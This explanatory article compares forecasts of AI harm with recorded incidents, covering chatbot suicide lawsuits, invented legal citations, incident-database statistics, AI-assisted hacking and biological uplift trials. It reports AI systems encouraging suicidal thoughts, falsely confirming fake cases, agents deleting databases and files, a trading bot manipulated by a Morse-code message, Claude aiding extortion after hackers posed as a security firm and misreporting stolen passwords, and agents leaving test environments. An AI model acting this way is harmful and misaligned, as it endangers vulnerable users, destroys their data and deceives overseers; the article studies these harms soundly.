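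The lawsuits concern individual deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, and announced its bankruptcy that October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

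The transcripts are more informative than a settlement or a bankruptcy, neither of which establishes cause. They can show a chatbot responding dangerously to someone in crisis, which is a failure whether or not it changed the outcome. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and that safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. A test with one question and one answer would miss a failure that develops over weeks.

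OpenAI was still working on better tests for distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It later built some deliberately hard ones, on which a perfect score was 1. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August model scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health, while an October version scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI both wrote the tests and trained the model, so the improvement in ordinary use may well be smaller. Still, because OpenAI improved the model this much in two months, it could probably have made substantial progress earlier if it had ranked the problem higher. It added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only that October, more than a year after the GPT-4o system card had named it.

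### Careless use

Overreliance is the harm that OpenAI described best in advance. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that people might use the model in fields they didn't know well, where they would struggle to spot mistakes, and that they would check less as models improved. Invented facts could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because people would learn to trust the models.

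In a well-known example from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined them $5,000 that June.

The publicity did not stop others. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving material that AI invented, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 700 entries from around the world. Many involved people representing themselves. The entries are a tiny share of all court cases, but the true number must be higher, because a false citation enters the database only if somebody checks it and the court comments on it. The harm in each case is usually modest. Judges and opponents waste time, and the person who filed the document may pay a fine or lose credibility.

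OpenAI had partly addressed the underlying problem of invented facts. On its own tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the previous model at avoiding invented facts about the world. OpenAI's defences against overreliance were weaker. They were mainly documentation, cautious wording in the model's answers and advice to developers, and the company's early studies suggested that cautious wording might lead people to trust the model more. OpenAI also prohibited the use of its models to offer legal advice, but the lawyers used one anyway.

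OpenAI could train GPT-4 to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but it couldn't use refusals to prevent wrong answers when a lawyer asked for relevant cases, because that request was legitimate. The weak protection against wrong answers therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI considered the risk unimportant.

Threat models made before deployment put less emphasis on harm to people who never use a chatbot but have to read what others produce with one. In February 2023 *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, stopped accepting stories after receiving about 500 machine-written ones in less than three weeks, alongside some 700 by human authors. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used on a vast number of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 described a real flaw,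 and many were AI-generated nonsense stated with confidence.

These floods put the burden on the recipient, like the junk messages Postel described. None of the twelve headings in the GPT-4 card covers them. OpenAI had warned of automated spam in 2019, but it was thinking of deliberate abuse. Many of the people who sent stories to *Clarkesworld* or reports to curl hoped for a small payment, and some may have believed their submissions were good.

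OpenAI's tests for political harm also concentrated on deliberate abuse, in this case disinformation, and only touched on honest mistakes. But a voter who is mistakenly given the wrong deadline can miss the chance to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting in that year's midterms. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, including about one in three from Claude, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

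Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the test, replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. Neither the test nor any official record shows how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place because of a chatbot. Voters who turn up on the wrong day have no particular reason to report it as an AI harm.

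## What do large comparisons of predicted and recorded harms show?

Individual cases such as Grok's sexualised images can show that a developer ranked a harm too low, but not how common that mistake is, because people remember the surprises better than the forecasts that came true. Three groups of researchers have each analysed hundreds of incidents to look for wider patterns. In the one study that also examined developers' warnings, malicious use made up a far larger share of recorded harms than of the risks developers mentioned. But the records come mostly from news reports, so they partly reflect what journalists notice.

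### What developers and researchers mention

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' warnings and researchers' views with actual harms. The developers' warnings come from Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists publish AI models and can attach a model card, a page that describes the model and its limitations. The researchers' views come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had gathered 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The harms come from the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors collect news reports and combine those about the same event into one entry. The database contained 869 incidents in January 2025.

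The researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards in July 2024 and had GPT-4o extract the risks the cards mentioned. GPT-4o then sorted those risks and the incidents into seven categories. On a sample of 50 risks, its results matched those of human reviewers 84% of the time.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Recorded incidents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% | 17 |
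| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% | 13 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% | 3 |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% | 18 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% | 5 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | about 1.4% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% | 1.4 |

Rao and colleagues put developers' share for social, economic and environmental harm only at "under 2%", and 1.4% is what the other six categories leave over. To measure how far apart the two columns are, one can add up the differences and halve the total:

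(17 + 13 + 3 + 18 + 5 + 2.6 + 1.4) ÷ 2 = 30 percentage points

Halving avoids counting the same gap twice, since every point missing from one category is an extra point in another. The result is 0 if the columns are identical and 100 if they have no category in common. A distance of 30 means that 30 of every 100 mentions by developers would have to move to another category to match the incidents, 18 of them to malicious use.

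However, the two columns are in almost the same order. Discrimination comes first in both and system failures second, and only misinformation and malicious use change places. Developers' two main concerns account for 51% of the incidents. On this evidence, developers mostly mention the right problems but give malicious use much too little space.

Researchers came closer to the incidents on malicious use, which made up 17% of the risks in the repository. They differed most from the incidents on social, economic and environmental harm, which made up 18% of their risks. They also gave more space to privacy and security (12%) and overreliance (7%), and less to misinformation (6%). Based on these figures, the researchers' risks differed from the incidents by at least 23 percentage points.

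The model cards are limited evidence of what developers think. Only about 2% of them mentioned any risk, because most had no risk section and most of the rest had left the template blank. Many publishers copied their warnings from another card, and Rao and colleagues counted every copy, so the 37,401 mentions in their comparison cover only 2,863 distinct risks. Hugging Face's template has a section headed "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", which probably helps explain why bias and technical limitations make up 81% of the mentions.

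The cards and the incidents also concern different systems. Someone who publishes a small model for sorting documents has no obvious reason to warn about deepfake fraud, and the incident database includes a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The 4% figure therefore shows little about frontier developers, who write much longer risk assessments and have named phishing and impersonation in them since GPT-2.

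### Who misuses generative AI, and who suffers

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Two researchers read every case and recorded what went wrong, what harm followed and who suffered it. In 198 incidents, or 40%, somebody had used AI maliciously. Most of these cases involved deepfakes, which people used to impersonate company executives, invent political scenes, make sexual images or promote scams. The next most common causes were developers' collection of training data (86 incidents), the use of AI where people expected human work (80) and facts that AI invented (56).

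Only six incidents involved a use that the developer had failed to anticipate. This fits the cases described earlier, in which developers ranked harms too low more often than they missed them. But the count is weak evidence, because news stories about scams rarely mention what the developer had expected. OpenAI's failure to foresee some of the misuse of GPT-3 became known because the company wrote about it.

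Most of the victims had not used the AI system involved. They were harmed mainly by malicious use, or by AI work that somebody passed off as human, while users were harmed mainly by invented facts. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model's capabilities mostly protects its users, and that protecting everyone else also requires studying how people use the model. Their data includes the flood of machine-written submissions to magazines, a type of harm they added because they had not found it in earlier lists.

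An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found the opposite, with most of the harm falling on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI. That is plausible, since deepfakes usually target someone other than the user, but the methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand. When a report did not make clear whether any harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

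In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google looked more closely at motive and skill. They collected 191 cases of deliberate misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people exploited an ordinary feature of the tools, such as voice imitation, and most cases required little technical skill. Nearly all the attacks on the AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers. The team found only two real attacks, and in one of those, artists used a tool to stop AI companies from training on their work.

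The most common goal was to influence opinion, at 27%, followed by making a profit at 21% and scams at 18%. These percentages come from a table that counts tactics, and one case could involve several, although Marchal and colleagues present them as shares of cases. The order also depends on how one draws the categories. "Profit" covered mass-produced books and paid "undressing" services, so combining it with scams makes money the leading motive, at 39%. The opinion category, like the 78 election cases from 2024, included some fairly ordinary campaigning, such as images that made a candidate look strong. Cyberattacks and terrorism together made up less than 3%.

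These cases are dated, since the study ended before AI agents came into wide use. News reports are also likely to exaggerate the finding about skill, because skilled attackers have a better chance of escaping notice.

### Fraud and AI agents in the newer records

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries into the repository's seven categories. An earlier version attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of incidents from 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in this category, 329 came under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", which is defined to also include blackmail, cheating and humiliating sexual images.

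Malicious actors remain the largest category in the current version of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its data show that the share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Very few of the recent malicious incidents were cyberattacks, although cyberattacks are a main subject of frontier developers' threat models.

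If malicious use was 57% of incidents in 2025, that category alone would put the distance from developers' mentions at 53 points or more. The developers' model cards date from July 2024, and the mix of reported incidents changed afterwards, not developers' ability to anticipate harm. Part of the difference may also come from the two projects' separate methods of classification. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for TIME, Booth (2026) found that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of misinformation and of discrimination, the risk developers had mentioned most, fell in 2025.

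Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, reviews its new entries every three months. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton (2026) described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Scams were the largest group among the 109 entries added between February and April, with 22 by Atherton's count. The same kind of scam often appears in several countries, using the face of a different local person in each. In Albania, a fake video used a well-known emergency doctor to sell a miracle cream, and in Croatia scammers used the footballer Luka Modrić.

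Scams were again the largest group between May and July, with 27 of 148 new entries, according to Atherton. Another 25 were about political influence, 19 about errors in court filings and other formal documents, and 12 about sexual images. Lawyers and consultants are still submitting invented sources more than three years after the Avianca case. The new entries include an emergency bankruptcy motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms.

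The newest cluster of incidents involves AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can change files, accounts or software. A coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of the company PocketOS while working on a test version of the company's software. Another agent wiped a user's entire D: drive when it was supposed to clear one project's temporary files. A third allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a computer desktop. Some people have also deliberately attacked or misused agents. In May 2026, someone on X reportedly used a Morse code message to get a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens.

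In the accidents, the victim was usually the person who had given the agent the task. If agents cause a growing share of harm, most victims may no longer be outsiders. The mix of incidents might also move back towards developers' concerns, because deleting the wrong files is a system failure, a category developers mention more than any other except discrimination.

Atherton's counts don't yet show a rise in agent failures and AI-assisted cybercrime. He put 12 entries from February to April in the groups for these harms, and 11 entries from May to July in a combined group, out of a larger total. However, several notable incidents from late July missed the cutoff for the second review.

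### What the records leave out

Even when journalists report a harm, it enters the AI Incident Database only if someone submits or finds the story. Atherton told TIME that greater media scrutiny of AI explains part of the rise in incidents, and that news reports cover only a fraction of the harm people experience. Legal duties to report incidents have so far done little to fill this gap because they apply only to the most serious ones.

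Li and colleagues suspect that news reports over-represent deepfakes, which the public easily understands, and under-represent AI use that people hide at work or in universities. Marchal and colleagues note that a company that discovers criminals using AI to disguise malicious software may keep this private.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. After noticing reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without those 14, the political group would have dropped from second place to joint sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of frequency. His search made the database less dependent on English-language news, but the changing coverage makes it hard to compare quarters.

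The number of incidents also depends on the definition. The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically and includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. It listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, while the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618 at the end of July. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, so a rising count may partly reflect growing news coverage of AI.

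Each entry counts once in any table of shares, however large the harm. The scam entries from May to July include one about a woman in Ontario who lost $14,000 to a fake video of the YouTube star MrBeast. Another is about a software platform that scam networks used, which was linked to $75 million in proceeds, more than 5,000 times the woman's loss.

The MIT tracker tries to deal with this problem by having a language model rate how serious each incident was, but people disagree about the right rating. Two experts independently rated ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the ratings the experts settled on after discussion at least as well as the experts had first matched each other, but that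 is a low standard. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, found one reason for such disagreement, which is that uncertainty about an incident's cause, extent and severity is unavoidable.

If the severity ratings are reliable, minor cases do not explain all of the growth in malicious use. Its share has also risen among incidents that caused moderate or severe harm of several kinds, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository.

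Slow harms are a bigger problem, because better news coverage would not fix it. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event. If illustrators gradually lose work to image generators, the harm does not happen on any particular day. The MIT AI Risk Repository found no more than three social, economic or environmental incidents in any year, and only one incident in the whole database that scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

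The gap between 18% of researchers' risks and 4% of incidents is therefore not evidence that researchers exaggerated these harms. Nor does the comparison support Rao and colleagues' description of the researchers' concern as forward-looking. Wage surveys and figures for data centres' electricity use would be much better evidence for judging either view. Overreliance has the same problem, since someone who slowly loses a skill by relying on a chatbot will not make the news. The category's 2% share also depends on how incidents are classified. If a lawyer files invented cases, for example, a classifier might label the incident overreliance, misinformation or a system failure.

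A mention of a risk is not necessarily a forecast of how often it will occur. In the MIT repository, a framework that divides environmental harm into five entries adds five times as much to the count for that harm as one that treats it as a single risk.

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts to forecast how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Later evidence could test these forecasts, but counting news reports would be a poor way to do it, because the experts estimated the severity of the harm and not the number of incidents.

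### How much bias would overturn the findings?

Since nobody knows how strongly the news favours malicious use, it helps to ask how strong the bias would have to be. In Rao and colleagues' data, 22 of every 100 recorded incidents involved malicious use and 78 did not. Suppose that the true share was only 4%, the same as in developers' mentions. Alongside the 78 other incidents there would then be about 3.25 malicious ones, because 3.25 is 4% of 81.25. Malicious incidents would have to be nearly seven times as likely as others to enter the database:

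22 ÷ 3.25 = 6.8

For researchers, whose share was 17%, the same calculation gives a bias of only 1.4. A bias that small is plausible because journalists readily cover deepfakes. Rao and colleagues conclude that both researchers and developers overlook malicious use, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion for researchers. The three-point gap between developers' mentions and incidents for misinformation is even weaker evidence, since GPT-4o's classification errors alone could account for it.

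A sevenfold bias is harder to believe, but it is possible, because millions of small errors by AI systems never become news. Evidence from outside the media shows that fraud with AI is common. The FBI received almost 14 times as many complaints about AI-related crime in 2025 as the AI Incident Database had entries in total by July 2026. The finding that people who publish models on Hugging Face seldom mention this common harm is much more reliable than the exact gap of 30 points, which would change with the categories, the year and how copied warnings are treated.

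The finding that misuse often takes little skill is also reliable, since a large number of examples is enough to support it. But these studies can't establish that skilled misuse is rare, because reporters are most likely to miss that kind. News coverage may likewise exaggerate the proportion of victims who never used the AI system, but there are clearly a great many such victims.

The yearly rise in fraud's share is less certain. It appears consistently in the MIT tracker, and cloning a face or a voice became much easier over the same period. But journalists' interest in deepfakes also grew. The FBI did not count AI-related complaints separately until 2025, so its 2026 figures will allow the first year-to-year comparison that does not depend on news coverage.

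## Which warnings came true, and when does a missing harm refute a forecast?

In the incident studies, researchers start from recorded harms and check whether anyone had mentioned them. They can also start from a dated list of warnings and check what happened. One such list appears in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published that February by 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI. It describes 19 ways people might use AI to do harm, with technology that existed then or seemed plausible within five years. Many of these have happened in some form, though often later than expected or carried out by someone other than the expected attacker. Biological weapons are not among the 19. Many developers now put them at the top of their own lists, but there is still too little evidence to say whether that warning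 is right.

### The 2018 scenarios

The table lists ratings for eight of the scenarios as of late 2026. "Common" means the harm happens routinely somewhere in the world, "rare" means there are only scattered cases, and "absent" means there is no publicly known case.

| Scenario | Words from 2018 | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that win a victim's trust | "engaging people in longer dialogues" | Common | Scams such as Date Bait |
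| Finding software flaws | "speed up the discovery of new vulnerabilities" | Common | Large companies do it routinely, but less is known about criminals |
| Automated hacking | "autonomously or in concert with humans" | Common with a person directing it, rare with little direction | Extortion and espionage cases from 2025 |
| Terrorist use of commercial systems | "using drones or autonomous vehicles to deliver explosives" | Rare | A few drone attacks outside war zones |
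| Expert weapons for unskilled attackers | "self-aiming, long-range sniper rifles" | Absent | No known attack by an unskilled person |
| State surveillance | "to suppress dissent" | Common | Policing in Xinjiang, in western China |
| Forged videos of leaders | "inflammatory comments they never actually made" | Common | Fakes of President Zelensky in 2022 and of many politicians since |
| Flooding a channel with false or useless material | "swamp information channels with noise" | Unclear | Floods are common, but few senders seem to have wanted to block anything |

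Some of these successes took more foresight than others. The month the list came out, Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources to pick out people for investigation. The surveillance scenario therefore largely described something that already existed. Brundage and colleagues showed more foresight about fraud. They expected criminals to imitate voices, and in March 2019 fraudsters used what seems to have been a cloned voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. They also suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language, and the Date Bait gang later used ChatGPT to overcome that barrier.

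The timing was less accurate. The five years ended in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, and most of the evidence in the table is more recent. Brundage and colleagues also cite a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The first detailed public accounts of AI doing much of the work in a real break-in date from 2025.

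The attackers also sometimes differed from those predicted. The best-known killing with an AI-assisted gun was of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020. According to The New York Times, Israeli agents fired a machine gun by remote control while software corrected its aim. The technology helped one of the world's most capable intelligence services, and there is no sign yet that it has helped amateurs. The people who flooded *Clarkesworld* with stories wanted to be paid and gained nothing from disrupting the magazine.

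None of the 19 scenarios involves sexual images, although deepfake pornography had appeared on Reddit a few months earlier. Careless use and emotional dependence are also missing, but Brundage and colleagues had limited themselves to deliberate misuse.

This record is hard to judge. Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and they attached no probabilities. Any long list of plausible harms will contain some that happen, and a different choice of eight or a stricter definition of "common" would change the score. Their general prediction, that AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets, is easier to test. Computer crime is the best place to test it.

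### Cyberattacks

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped choose which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the threats to publish the stolen data. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November and attributed this operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got Claude to help by telling it that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences. According to the American law firm Paul Weiss, they went after about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. The hackers breached only a few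 of the targets. People still picked the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that did not work.

The extortion case fits the 2018 prediction well, since one person apparently did the work of a team. The espionage case fits less closely. A state-backed group could already do this kind of hacking, so AI mainly let it work faster and with fewer staff.

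Two cases cannot show that AI-assisted hacking is common, but the number of banned accounts is better evidence. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and that 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI to write malicious software. This count includes only the users one company caught, and it doesn't show how many victims they had or what they could have done without Claude. Anthropic cautioned in September 2026 that the cases in its latest threat report "aren't typical misuse", according to an Associated Press story carried by the Florida radio station WDBO. Hackers therefore commonly use AI, but operations that AI runs mostly by itself still seem to be rare.

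They may not stay rare for long. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

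The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 prominent organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may simply have searched much harder. In curl's code, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

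*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were ahead of even the faster trend.

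*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were warning that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Brundage and colleagues had expected something close to this eight years earlier. They had not covered accidents, however, and in 2026 AI agents also left their test environments and reached outside systems.

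### Biological weapons

No publicly known mass-casualty biological attack has involved AI. The available evidence comes from uplift studies like the one Anthropic ran. These studies test an earlier step, namely whether AI helps untrained people do the necessary work.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the first trials found little effect from using a model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and saw at most a mild improvement that could have been chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model.

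Newer models help much more with questions on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

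Laboratory work is a more realistic test. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and had no instructor or written protocol. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with language models finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

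The trial's result surprised the experts. Before the trial, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. Their median forecast was that 27% of the people with models would succeed. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 16%, which was closer to the truth than the virologists' 40%.

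One explanation for the poor result is that novices lack skills that only practice can teach. Another is that the models often gave bad advice, as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to use a computer to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis implied that 56 people with models had chosen correctly and that 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded. But many had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit.

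The largest recent study tested plans, not laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased Amazon model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been made with the model. The researchers decided in advance that, to count as a material benefit, the model had to raise a score by at least a tenth of its scale and by more than chance would explain, both when people started from nothing and when they improved an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded it.

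Smaller studies add little so far. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a planning trial too small to give a statistically significant result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

The trials are good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn many novices into competent virologists. They are much weaker evidence about 2026 models or about people who already have some training, who may benefit more because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had stopped potentially dangerous biological research with Claude, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological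 weapons development*. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. These cases suggest that novices may be the wrong people to study, though they aren't evidence of five thwarted attacks, because research that could contribute to a weapon often has a peaceful purpose.

### What a quiet period can show

A harm may be absent because the warning was wrong, but also because the event is rare, safeguards worked, or the capability arrived only recently.

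The effect of rarity can be calculated. Suppose that attacks happen at random, at a steady average rate of r a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). A rate is hard to believe if it would produce such a quiet period less than 5% of the time, so the highest believable rate is the one at which that probability is exactly 0.05:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

With no attacks in the four years since ChatGPT came out, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year. This excludes only rates higher than about one attack every 16 months. Excluding a rate of 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack.

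Four years without an attack is still evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If one expert expected an attack every two years, the chance of seeing none in four years was about 14%. If another expected one every hundred years, it was 96%. The record is seven times as likely under the second forecast, which is a good reason to trust that expert more. But it hardly helps us choose between one attack in a hundred years and one in a thousand, because the lower rate makes four years without an attack only about 4% more likely.

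The formula also assumes a steady rate, which is unreasonable if a new model has just made attacks easier. In that case T should be counted from when attackers got the new capability. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that early fears about the model looked exaggerated a month after its release. A month is a twelfth of a year, so the upper bound would be 36 major attacks a year. Even that overstates the sceptics' evidence, because Anthropic had kept the model away from most potential attackers. The modest results on curl support the sceptics better because they concern the capability itself.

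### Harms that someone may have prevented

The best-known dispute about prevention concerns the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing them. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated.

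Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. This is the right kind of comparison, but factors other than their own preparation affected the outcome. Those that prepared little often depended less on computers, and they benefited when software companies sent corrected versions to all their customers. They could also repair faults after they appeared, which was often cheaper than searching for them beforehand.

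The faults were real. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, an uncorrected program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Before 2000, engineers could also set a computer's clock forward and see whether an unrepaired program failed. These tests gave direct evidence that a particular repair was necessary, but they could not show that thousands of small failures would have combined into a collapse, which was the most doubtful part of the warning.

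The closest equivalent for AI is to test a model without its safeguards. Active Site ran its trial on models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biological questions. The models still didn't produce a significant increase in success, so these filters were probably not the main thing stopping novices from making viruses in mid-2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the models kept their ordinary safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, which also suggests that safeguards were weak at the time. Stronger models with stronger safeguards need new tests, and prevention may be a much better explanation if they don't lead to the predicted harm.

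### Warnings that cannot fail

Someone who predicts a catastrophe can say after every quiet year that such events are rare, that the precautions worked or that the dangerous model has only just arrived. All three excuses can be valid, but if no evidence could ever count against a warning, it is not a forecast, and nobody should credit its author with having been right.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to a testable forecast than most. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that, without suitable safeguards, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026. The forecast had a date and a condition, but neither an attack nor the absence of one would have shown that he was wrong, because "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60% and developers did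 add safeguards.

Anyone who issues a warning should therefore state what would count as the event, by what date, with what probability and who will count. That is enough to test a forecast of a common harm. Brundage and colleagues could have written, for example, that there was a 70% chance that police in at least ten countries would confirm frauds with cloned voices by February 2023. If the forecast depends on safeguards, it needs one probability with them and another without. Anyone who later credits the safeguards should also be able to show that people attempted the harm more, or succeeded more often, with models that lacked them.

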